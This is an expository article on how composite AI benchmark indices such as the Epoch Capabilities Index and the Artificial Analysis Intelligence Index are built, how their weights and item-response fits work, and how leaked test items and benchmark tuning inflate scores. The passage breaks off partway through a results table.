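# Validity of composite AI benchmark indices under item contamination and optimisation

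## What a composite index claims to measure

A composite AI benchmark index is one number that combines a model's scores on several tests by a fixed rule. People treat it as a measure of the model's general ability and use it to compare models and track how fast AI improves. Two well-known examples are the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that evaluates AI models. Such an index becomes a doubtful measure of general ability if test questions have leaked into the models' training data or if developers tune their models to the tests. Schools have long faced a similar problem with pupils who practise for the exam, and most of the theory for dealing with it comes from educational and psychological testing.

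OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scores 150 on the Epoch index, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130. Epoch AI chose these two values to give the scale a convenient range, and calls absolute values meaningless. The 20-point gap is meaningful if the index works. Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so in theory a step from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a step from 140 to 150. It also reports that, when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete about half the time. Taken literally, this means GPT-5's time horizon is about sixteen times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. That is a strong inference to draw from 20 points, and Epoch AI itself warns that the index overestimates models when developers optimise them for particular benchmarks.

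### Items, benchmarks and inflated scores

An item is a single question or task that a grader scores on its own, such as a multiple-choice physics question. A benchmark is a set of items, and a composite index combines the scores of several benchmarks. The construct is the ability that a test or index is meant to measure, such as mathematical reasoning. Nobody can measure a construct directly, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out, so one has to infer it from the answers.

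Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers train on text from the web and many benchmarks are published there. Optimisation, or tuning, is training, selecting or configuring a model to raise its score on known benchmarks. Developers can do this without any leaked items, for instance by training on thousands of new problems in the benchmark's format.

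Score inflation is the part of a score gain that exceeds the gain in the construct. Suppose a model's score on a mathematics benchmark rises from 60% to 72% between two versions, while its success on fresh problems of the same kind and difficulty rises from 60% to 67%. Then seven of the 12 points are real and five are inflation. Contamination and optimisation need not cause inflation. A leaked item that left no trace in the model has no effect on the score, and tuning on mathematics problems may well make a model better at mathematics. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, describe how inflation can end with a benchmark that measures familiarity with its own structure.

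### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Validity is how well evidence supports a stated interpretation or use of a score. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) quotes nearly the same definition from the American professional standards for testing. On this definition, an index can be valid only for a particular interpretation or use.

The idea goes back to Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They imagine a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough evidence for using the test to predict sweating. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety takes more evidence, because other explanations also fit the correlation. The test might measure academic ambition, for example, and ambitious students sweat when they fail. To rule that out, one could show that X correlates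 with other people's ratings of tenseness and with a separate anxiety scale, but not with social class or career aims. Cronbach and Meehl therefore conclude that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Each kind of inference drawn from a test needs its own evidence, and some may be supported while others are not.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, widened this into a single account that also covered the actions people base on scores. He stressed that a score depends on who takes the test as well as on the items, so an interpretation that holds for one population may fail for another. For example, people write school science exams for other people, and so leave out what everybody knows. Davis (2018), in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research*, notes that a watermelon will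 not fit into a sandwich bag, even if you fold it. A pupil who passes the exam surely knows this, but drawing the same conclusion about a computer program requires separate evidence. This reasoning does not depend on any model's abilities, so it still applies even though models have changed enormously since 2018.

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, turned the principle into a procedure. Validators first write out the chain of inferences and assumptions that leads from the score to the conclusion, then look for evidence on the weakest links. Kane complained that they otherwise gather whatever evidence is convenient. In his later version, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises, the chain has four links: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. A law firm that considers buying access to GPT-5 because of its score of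 150 assumes that the graders' marks reflect what the model did (scoring), that the model would do as well on other items of the same kind (generalisation), that success on such items carries over to contracts and briefs (extrapolation), and that this is good enough to justify the purchase (decision). Leaked items undermine generalisation, because a model that has memorised answers may miss similar new questions, and the later links depend on that step. Kane adds in a 2013 article that validating what a score means does not validate a decision based on it, and that rejecting a use of the score does not necessarily invalidate its meaning.

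A narrower claim needs less evidence. Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science Topics*, say that their scores reflect observed performance and not underlying competence. This caution is appropriate, though the word "understanding" in their title suggests competence.

Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, describes a dissenting "instrument-based" approach, on which tests themselves are valid or invalid. This approach has some appeal because a thermometer, for example, either responds to temperature or does not. But a single verdict on a whole index is too coarse when people use it for several purposes, as the example of three models below shows.

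### Too narrow or too broad

Messick names two major threats to validity. Construct under-representation means the test is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means the test is too broad, so scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. He thought both affected every assessment.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) provides an AI example of under-representation. It reports an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions against the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% went to the tendency to hallucinate (to state falsehoods as fact) and 31.2% to reliable performance. Evading human oversight, self-replication and autonomous AI development got none. An index of those benchmarks could be free of leaks and still give a regulator no basis for judging loss of control.

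Construct-irrelevant variance can push scores down or up. A physics exam in needlessly difficult prose makes poor readers look worse at physics than they are. Messick calls the upward case construct-irrelevant easiness, and gives the example of a music sight-reading exercise in which some players happen to have practised the piece. Contamination has the same effect on a language model's scores. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found signs of it in a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. Ten "anchor" benchmarks link older and newer models on that scale. Zhu could test nine of them for whether models of equal estimated ability but different release years got different scores, and on six they did. Contamination could produce this pattern, because a model can only have seen a benchmark that existed when its developer trained it. But Zhu concedes that models from different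 years differ in other ways too, so the pattern is a reason to suspect contamination in those six benchmarks but doesn't establish it.

Which variation in scores counts as irrelevant depends on the question. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face. About 9% of the variance in scores was associated with who had contributed the model, and about 4% with the model's architecture. That 9% is noise when comparing architectures, but it is the variance of interest when studying training recipes.

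### Ranking, trend and untested work

People mainly use an index to rank the models available at one date, to track progress from one date to another, and to infer how a model will do on work that no benchmark covers. Buyers often care most about the last of these. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that researchers assess language models as general-purpose systems, while users typically want to know about their own tasks.

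Inflation harms some of these uses more than others. Suppose an index is a plain average of percentage scores and includes three current models, A, B and C. Suppose also that the best model a year ago scored 50, with no inflation.

| | No inflation | Every current model gains 5 | Only C gains 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 65 | 60 |
| Model B | 55 | 60 | 55 |
| Model C | 50 | 55 | 57 |
| Best model a year ago | 50 | 50 | 50 |
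| Apparent progress of the best model | 10 | 15 | 10 |

If leaked items add 5 points to every current model's score, the ranking and the gaps between the models stay the same. Someone who only wants to pick the best of the three can still do so. The trend is wrong, however, because the best model seems to have improved by 15 points in a year when it really improved by 10. The level is also wrong, because A would solve fewer than 65% of similar new tasks. If the score of last year's best model had also been inflated by 5 points, the trend would be right but the level would still be wrong.

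If only C's score is inflated, by 7 points, C overtakes B and the ranking becomes wrong, but A still has the highest score, 60, so the trend in the top score doesn't change. The harm done by a given amount of inflation therefore depends on which models' scores are inflated, when the inflation occurred, and what the reader wants to know.

In Zhu's study, a ranking of models held up while another use of the same capability scale suffered. Zhu used the scale to estimate how fast the price of AI falls at constant quality. Refitting it without the six suspect benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of 496 models (the rank correlation was 0.998). But the estimated fall in price went from about 40% to 59% a year with all ten anchor benchmarks, depending on how measurement error is handled, to about 29% to 32% without the six. A price index uses the distances between models, and a ranking can stay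 the same when those distances change. However, under the treatment of error that Zhu had specified in advance, the change in the price trend is smaller and could be zero. The capability gain of the models on sale also stayed about the same, while the extra price associated with extra capability roughly halved. Dropping six benchmarks also changes the scale in ways other than removing score inflation.

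Two rankings can correlate highly over a long list and still differ greatly at the top, which is the part people mostly consult. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the leaderboard by an estimate of general ability that adjusted for size, tuning and contributor. The new order correlated 0.86 with the old one, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

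### Indices that reflect an ability and indices that define one

Behind all this is a question about what kind of thing the index is. One possibility is that models really do have an underlying general ability, and that benchmark scores are symptoms of it. Psychometricians call this a reflective model and write it as

*yᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ*

where *yᵢ* is the score on benchmark *i*, *η* is the ability, *λᵢ* is how strongly that benchmark responds to the ability, and *εᵢ* is everything else. The ability comes first and the scores follow: raise *η* and every score with a positive *λᵢ* should tend to rise.

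The other possibility is that the index has no existence apart from its parts. Its makers choose benchmarks and weights, and the index is whatever comes out:

*I = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₖyₖ*

This is a defined, or formative, index. The standard example, used by Edwards and Bagozzi and many others, is socioeconomic status. A pay rise increases a person's status but leaves their education unchanged, because no hidden "status" produces both income and education.

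Epoch AI treats its index as reflective. It likens the index to an IQ test and says it designed it to capture a broad underlying capability. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that using reflective models consistently requires holding that the attribute really exists. The statistics alone cannot prove that it does. Epoch AI fits its scale with item response theory, a family of models that estimate test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together from the results. *Formative and Reflective Models* argues that the Rasch model, the simplest of these, cannot distinguish an ability that causes the scores from a composite formed from them, because it works from associations.

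A reflective index therefore needs evidence from outside the fit. It should correlate strongly with other measures of the same ability (convergent evidence) and weakly with measures of different things (discriminant evidence). *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.95 between the Epoch index and an index of different benchmarks, across 118 model versions. Zhu's scale correlates 0.93 with the Epoch index, though Zhu took the benchmark scores from Epoch AI's own database and remarks that almost any competent measure would pass such a check. A more serious problem is that if scores in both indices are inflated in the same way, the inflation will also contribute to their correlation. Discriminant evidence is harder to find. The reflective model also implies that scores on different items should be uncorrelated once the ability is accounted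 for. Hardy and colleagues found a strong general factor (a single statistical dimension behind much of the correlation among tests), so one number does capture something real in these data, but they also found remaining links between items that none of their six candidate structures could explain.

A defined index needs a different defence, in which its makers justify their choice of parts and weights but do not have to show that the parts correlate. *Beyond headcount and human capital* (2026) repeats a standing objection to composites in development policy, that nobody can judge whether an index is acceptable until its makers reveal how much of one component they would trade for another. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) shows that the stated weights may also differ from the effective ones. A benchmark on which every model scores between 88 and 92 will hardly affect the ranking, even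 if it nominally counts for a quarter of the index.

A defined index is whatever its rule produces, so it is immune to inflation only if it means "the average mark on these ten question sets, however the model came by the answers", which hardly anyone wants to know. If its makers say that it sums up how well a model writes code or does mathematics, each part is again a claim about an ability, and leaked items undermine that claim in the usual way. A defined index also gives weaker grounds for predicting performance on untested work, because its definition contains no common ability that the new work could also depend on. Anyone who wants to use it for such predictions has to collect results on that work and check whether the index predicts them.

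## How benchmark scores are combined into one number

Artificial Analysis defines its index as a weighted average of scores on nine evaluations, and chooses both the evaluations and the weights. Epoch AI's index is reflective, meaning that it estimates the capability values that best reproduce the benchmark scores.

### A weighted average

Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, current in November 2026, has four categories worth 25% each. Artificial Analysis divides these categories among nine evaluations and counts one of them as two separate components. The last two columns of the table show how the index is calculated for an invented model.

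| Category | Evaluation | Weight | Score (0–100) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 (long business projects) | 15% | 50 | 7.5 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA (workflows across office software) | 5% | 70 | 3.5 |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 5% | 20 | 1.0 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source software) | 15% | 40 | 6.0 |
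| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 10% | 60 | 6.0 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research workflows) | 15% | 50 | 7.5 |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset (research-level physics) | 10% | 60 | 6.0 |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1, accuracy (factual questions) | 10% | 50 | 5.0 |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1, non-hallucination | 5% | 40 | 2.0 |
| General | HLE-Diamond (very hard academic questions) | 10% | 60 | 6.0 |
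| Index | | 100% | | 50.5 |

The same arithmetic works for real models. At the launch of version 5 in October, which kept the same weights, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 46% on FrontierCode, 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, 61% on CritPt and 68% on HLE-Diamond. These scores contribute 6.9 + 8.85 + 6.1 + 6.8 = 28.65 points, from half of the total weight. The model's index was 58, so the other half supplied about 29 points, an average score of about 59 on the remaining components. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the November leader at 65.

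Points are harder to earn on some evaluations than on others because the grading is much stricter. On GDP.pdf, an attempt counts only if it meets every criterion, and the best model in October scored 33%. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for each objective completed, as long as the model breaks none of the task's prohibitions, and the best model there scored 78%.

AA-Omniscience contributes two scores to the index, accuracy and hallucination rate. Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining, and the index uses 100% minus that rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a hallucination rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), so it earns 0.05 × 41 = 2.05 points out of a possible 5. If the model declined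 every question it now gets wrong, it would gain 2.95 points without answering any more questions correctly, which is more than the one-point gap between the next two models on the list.

AA-Briefcase has no percentage score, so it needs a conversion. Three language models serve as judges and compare pairs of submissions for quality of analysis and for presentation. Artificial Analysis combines these comparisons with a pass rate on fixed criteria into an Elo rating. Elo ratings come from chess: the larger the gap between two ratings, the more often the higher-rated side should win. The formula for the index is

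*score = clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)*

where "clamp" means that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. The scale gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at medium effort, a rating of 1000, which converts to 0.25. The invented model in the table has a rating of 1500, which converts to 0.50. The best model at the October launch, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had 1812, which converts to 0.656 and is worth 9.84 index points.

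Between 500 and 2500, every 100 Elo points add 0.75 points to the index. Artificial Analysis chose the 2000 in the formula and reserves the right to change it as models improve. If it had divided by 1000 instead, every rating gap below the new ceiling of 1500 would have counted double, even though the official weight would still have been 15%. Artificial Analysis also freezes each model's rating when it adds the model, so adding later models doesn't change earlier ratings.

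### A curve for each benchmark

Epoch AI sets no weights by hand. Its starting point is item response theory, which psychometricians developed for exams of varying difficulty, where 50% on a hard paper may show more ability than 70% on an easy one. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that a test-taker gets an item right depends on the gap between the person's ability and the item's difficulty, multiplied by a slope for that item. (The Rasch model is the special case in which all slopes are equal.) Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same curve to whole benchmarks:

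*score(m, b) = σ(α_b [C_m − D_b]) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b [C_m − D_b]))*

Here *C_m* is the capability of model *m*, *D_b* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α_b* is the benchmark's slope. *C_m* becomes the model's index value. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The S-shaped curve rises almost in a straight line around that point and flattens near 0% and 100%, where the benchmark is too hard or too easy to separate models.

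The steeper a benchmark's slope, the narrower the range of index values over which it is useful. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, with ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with an index value of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model with a value of 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

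When a whole benchmark is treated as one item, the fit uses only each model's overall percentage. It therefore treats two models that both score 60% the same, even if one got every old question right and failed the new ones while the other's correct answers were spread evenly. The first pattern would be a reason to suspect leaked items, but the overall percentage hides it.

Before fitting, Epoch AI also rescales the scores so that random guessing gives zero, according to its *Included benchmarks*. On a four-option test, where guessing yields 25%, a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25) / 75 = 60%. It also corrects for known errors in the questions. The first version of the easier tiers of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43%, so Epoch AI treats 57% as the maximum and a raw 40% becomes 70%. Where a model has results at several effort settings, Epoch AI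 keeps the highest score on each benchmark. This is sensible for measuring the upper end of a model's abilities, but it slightly favours models that evaluators have run more often, because the highest of several noisy results tends to overstate the model's ability. Epoch AI excludes Elo ratings because the curve requires scores between 0 and 1.

### Comparing models that never took the same test

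Models from different years often share no benchmark, so the method compares them through other models whose benchmarks overlap with theirs. In a simple example, an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 0.1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 120. Model A takes only the easy benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 120. Model B scores 88% on the same benchmark, which the formula puts 20 points higher, at 140. B also scores 27% on the hard benchmark, which the formula puts about 10 points below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty must be about 150. Model C takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is also about 150, or 30 points above A's.

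An early data table from Epoch AI contains real chains of this kind. Meta's Llama 2-7B scored 17% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. GPT-4o mini scored 91% on GSM8K and 7% on a mock version of the AIME, a mathematics competition. GPT-5 (at medium effort) scored 87% on the mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath. Llama 2-7B and GPT-5 have no benchmark in common in that table, but both receive scores on the same combined scale, 98 and 150 respectively.

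The slopes are also unknown, and one bridging model is not enough to estimate them. If the hard benchmark had half the slope, B's score of 27% would mean that the benchmark is 20 points above B instead of 10. The method therefore needs several models of different strength on each benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks.

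### Fitting the curves

Ho and colleagues started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard optimisation program then adjusted all of them together to make the following quantity as small as possible:

*Σ (actual score − predicted score)² + penalty*

The penalty is L2 regularisation with strength 0.1. It grows with the squares of the parameters, which discourages extreme estimates based on little data.

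Epoch AI has since replaced this least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which starts with a range of plausible values for each parameter (a prior) and narrows it using the scores. The new fit uses a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1, and estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark. In the old fit, an error of five percentage points counted equally on every benchmark and at every score. It now counts more on benchmarks with less noise. The expected noise also shrinks towards the ends of the scale. A benchmark with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50% has a standard deviation of about 4 points at 95%.

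The new fit has no separate penalty term, but its priors on slope and noise have a similar effect. They pool information across benchmarks, so a benchmark with few results gets a slope close to the typical one. The priors on capability and difficulty are flat over a wide range and have little effect.

Whichever fit is used, the scores determine only relative positions. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The public index rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 points on the index. GPT-4's capability of 1.60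 in the paper converts to 125, close to the 125.7 in Epoch AI's early table.

Ho and colleagues excluded models with results on fewer than four benchmarks. Epoch AI keeps this minimum and now also requires at least four of a model's adjusted scores to lie between 10% and 90%, because scores outside that range are hard to convert into capability. On ARC-AGI, going from 50% to 52% adds 0.4 index points, while going from 97% to 99% adds more than 5, so a couple of ambiguous questions could change a model's index score substantially. Four benchmarks is still a low minimum for a claim about general ability, given that the index includes 59.

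Epoch AI estimates everything together, so it warns that new data may shift a model's value slightly even if nobody has tested that model again. In the example above, if further results showed that the hard benchmark's difficulty was 145 and not 150, C's value would drop by 5 points without C being retested. Difficulty estimates for new benchmarks are especially prone to revision. Few models do well on these benchmarks at first, so most results lie on the flat part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

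The anchors also cause values to move, because GPT-5 stays at 150 whatever new results it gets and the rest of the scale adjusts. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a value of 166, 36 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the other anchor. If new results for GPT-5 reduced the estimated distance between the two anchors by 5%, and the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-6 Astra stayed the same in the raw fit, those 36 points would become 36 / 0.95 = 37.9, and GPT-6 Astra would rise to about 168. This stretching keeps models in the same order, but anyone comparing values copied from the website in different months may see progress that never happened.

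### What the curve assumes

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully capture a model's capabilities, but they chose it for simplicity and then checked how well it worked. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average (R² = 0.81). The estimated capabilities also predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.85, against a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to compare. Combining benchmarks therefore seems to add information that most of them lack individually.

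The prediction errors follow a pattern, though. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several of them did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. Lee's figures show a similar split at the top of the index. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering, so a software company that chose between them by overall score would pick the model that scores lower on software engineering.

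*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the Epoch index with IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of its steps. This seems right. The fit treats two steps as equal when they have equal effects on a logistic curve. One could stretch the upper half of the capability scale, bend every curve to match, and predict exactly the same scores. The models would stay in the same order, but a steady trend might become an accelerating one. Epoch AI's claim that equal steps are equally impressive therefore depends on the choice of curve and can't be confirmed from benchmark scores alone.

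### Means, medians and win rates

Simpler rules can rank the same models differently, even with only a few results. The arithmetic mean is the sum of a model's scores divided by the number of benchmarks. The Artificial Analysis index is a mean with unequal weights. The median is the middle score when a model's scores are put in order. The mean win rate uses only the order of the models' scores on each benchmark. It is the share of other models that a model beats on each benchmark, averaged across benchmarks.

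| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Mean | Median | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 50% |
| Model Y | 70 | 55 | 45 | 57 | 55 | 67% |
| Model Z | 60 | 60 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 33% |

X wins on the mean, Z on the median and Y on the win rate. All three answers are correct. The mean lets a very high score make up for low ones, so X benefits from its 90. The median doesn't depend on how high that score is, so X's median would be the same if the 90 were a 51. The win rate favours Y because Y never comes last.

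Stanford University's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a family of public leaderboards, used the mean win rate when it began in 2022. This suited a collection of benchmarks with different kinds of metric, because counting wins only requires knowing which model scored higher on each benchmark. Its HELM Capabilities leaderboard of 2025 uses the mean score instead. The table shows two good reasons for such a switch. A win rate discards margins, so X's 20-point lead over Y on the first benchmark counts no more than each of Y's 5-point leads on the other two. It also depends on which other models are on the list. If two specialised models that score 80 and 82 on the first benchmark and 10 on the others join the list, X's win rate rises to 75% and Y's stays at 67%, so X overtakes Y although neither model's scores have changed. A mean score avoids both problems, but it requires every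 result to be on a comparable scale, so someone has to choose conversions such as the one for Elo ratings.

### Nominal weight and real influence

A little algebra shows why a benchmark's stated weight can differ from its effective one. For two models A and B, a weighted average gives

*I_A − I_B = w₁(y₁A − y₁B) + w₂(y₂A − y₂B) + …*

so a benchmark's influence on the ranking is its weight times the gap between the models.

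Suppose someone scores two models from Epoch AI's early table with an index that puts 60% of the weight on FrontierMath and 40% on the mock AIME.

| | FrontierMath (60%) | Mock AIME (40%) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (medium effort) | 8 | 64 | 30.4 |
| Grok-3 mini (high effort) | 6 | 78 | 34.8 |

o3-mini wins on the benchmark with the larger weight and still loses. Its 2-point lead on FrontierMath is worth 1.2 index points, while Grok-3 mini's 14-point lead on the mock AIME is worth 5.6. FrontierMath would need more than 87.5% of the weight to reverse the order. The same holds for the table as a whole, where scores run from 0% to 27% on FrontierMath and from 1% to 91% on the mock AIME. With these weights, FrontierMath can separate two models by 16 index points at most, and the mock AIME by 36.

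The Artificial Analysis index shows the same effect. At the October launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro by 58 to 46. Opus was ahead by 31 percentage points on HLE-Diamond, 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science and 16 on CritPt. After weighting, these leads contribute 3.1, 3.75 and 1.6 points, or about 8.5 of the 12-point gap. Three evaluations with 35% of the nominal weight therefore account for roughly 70% of the gap. Kimi had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a 10% weight, and this narrowed the gap.

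Index makers can bring the two kinds of weight closer together by standardising scores, which means subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation so that all benchmarks have the same spread. But the result then depends on which models are in the sample, as with win rates. Where all models score almost the same on a benchmark, standardising also magnifies differences that may be mostly noise. Even with equal spreads, a benchmark's influence over the whole ranking depends on how it correlates with the others, because benchmarks that agree with each other shift the ranking in the same direction.

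The Epoch index has no manually set weights, but some benchmarks still influence a model's score more than others, and each benchmark's influence varies with the model's capability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, share a difficulty of 145. For a model near that level, one extra point of capability should raise the ARC-AGI score by about 5 percentage points and the WeirdML score by 2. For a model at 165, which should already score 98% on ARC-AGI, the increases should be about 0.3 and 1.1 percentage points. In a least-squares fit, a benchmark's influence on a model's capability estimate is proportional to the square of this increase. ARC-AGI would therefore have almost seven times as much influence as WeirdML on the first model's estimate, and about a twelfth as much on the second's.

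## How leaked test items raise benchmark scores

Both kinds of index take benchmark scores as given, so any inflation in those scores carries over into the index. Leaked items are the most direct source of inflation. The size of the increase depends on how often and how late in training the item appeared, and on whether the model learned only the answer or a way of solving similar problems.

### How items get into training data

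The most obvious way for test items to reach a model is through web text. For *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) searched Google for items from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and had GPT-5 judge whether the results contained them exactly or nearly so. They found 47% of the items in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The true share may be higher, because in validation the search missed many items that human annotators found, while 86% of the items it flagged were online. An item on the web is not necessarily in any model's training data, but models tended to score higher on the items that were online.

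Test items also get into the smaller data sets that developers use to fine-tune models late in training. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found that the reinforcement learning data of the open model Olmo 3 contained, word for word, at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores for the model, and has since fixed the error. Outsiders could find the leaked items only because the team publishes its training data, which most developers don't.

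A filter that looks for matching text will usually miss a test item that has been paraphrased or translated. Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 GB of Olmo 3's training data for "semantic duplicates", examples that teach a model enough to solve a particular test item. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces (competitive programming) and for every problem in MBPP (short Python exercises). They then ran several developers' published filters on these duplicates, and the best filter removed 6.5% of them.

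The definition of a duplicate is broad. One MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is another function that does the same. Any large collection of Python code contains such a function, and learning from it would not be cheating. The 100% for MBPP is therefore weaker evidence of contamination than it sounds. The 76% for CodeForces is more worrying, but it depends on accurate judging. With 100 candidates per problem, a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of them would find a false duplicate for most problems, so Spiesberger and colleagues had a second, stronger model recheck the flagged pairs.

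Test items also leak through synthetic data. Developers now use models to write much of their training material, and a model that starts from a benchmark question will produce a paraphrase of it or the same question with a new worked solution. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore expect more duplicates in commercial training data than in Olmo's, but nobody outside the companies can count them.

### Recalling an answer and learning a method

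A model trained on a test item may recall the answer, which inflates its score. It may also have learned a method from the item, in which case whether the gain is inflation depends on how well the method works on other problems.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of models recalling test items. They trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. At around 100 copies, accuracy jumped to its ceiling. When they changed either the wording of the problems or the numbers, but not both, accuracy fell to practically zero, the same as for models that had never seen the test.

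Spiesberger and colleagues got a different result with a larger model. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a set of story-based reasoning puzzles, with solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy on that half rose from 66% to 88%. It also rose to 87% on the other half, which the model had not seen, so recall can't explain the gain there. Yet the score on TrueDetective, another set of mystery puzzles, stayed at 28%. They call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model improves on the benchmark but not on related ones. If people read MuSR as a measure of general reasoning, most of such a gain is inflation. However, guessing gives about 24% on TrueDetective, so that test may be too hard for Olmo 3 to show an improvement.

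Training on exact copies of half the MBPP items raised accuracy on those items by 17 points and on the other half by only 2. Training on reworded versions raised accuracy on both halves by 7 to 9 points, and also raised the score on HumanEval, a different coding benchmark, from 55% to 67%. The model seems to have learned mostly answers from the exact copies and some programming from the reworded versions.

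A model can also know how a test is scored. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models four well-known psychological questionnaires. The models filled in a missing key word correctly for 39% of the items on average, and GPT-5 did so for 79%. They named the trait each item measures almost perfectly, but this doesn't require a leak, because anyone who knows what extraversion is can work out which items measure it. The more advanced models could also choose answers that produced almost any score they were asked for. Knowing the scoring rules is enough to do this on a personality test, though not on a mathematics test.

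### A controlled leak in a reasoning model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately leaked six mathematics and science benchmarks into training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, to write out long reasoning before it answers. They trained one version on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of every benchmark question, about 3,700 examples in all. A stronger model, QwQ-32B, wrote the solutions to the leaked questions, so the leak is also an example of synthetic data made from tests. The clean version averaged 42.47% on the six benchmarks, and the contaminated version averaged 53.27%.

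The last column of the table comes from a separate comparison in the same paper, in which both versions had 10,000 clean examples and one also had three copies of half the questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | 15,000 clean (%) | 10,000 clean + full leak (%) | Gain (points) | Gain from half leak, equal clean data (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 50.8 | 58.5 | 7.7 | 9.4 |
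| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 41.7 | 59.1 | 17.4 | 9.2 |
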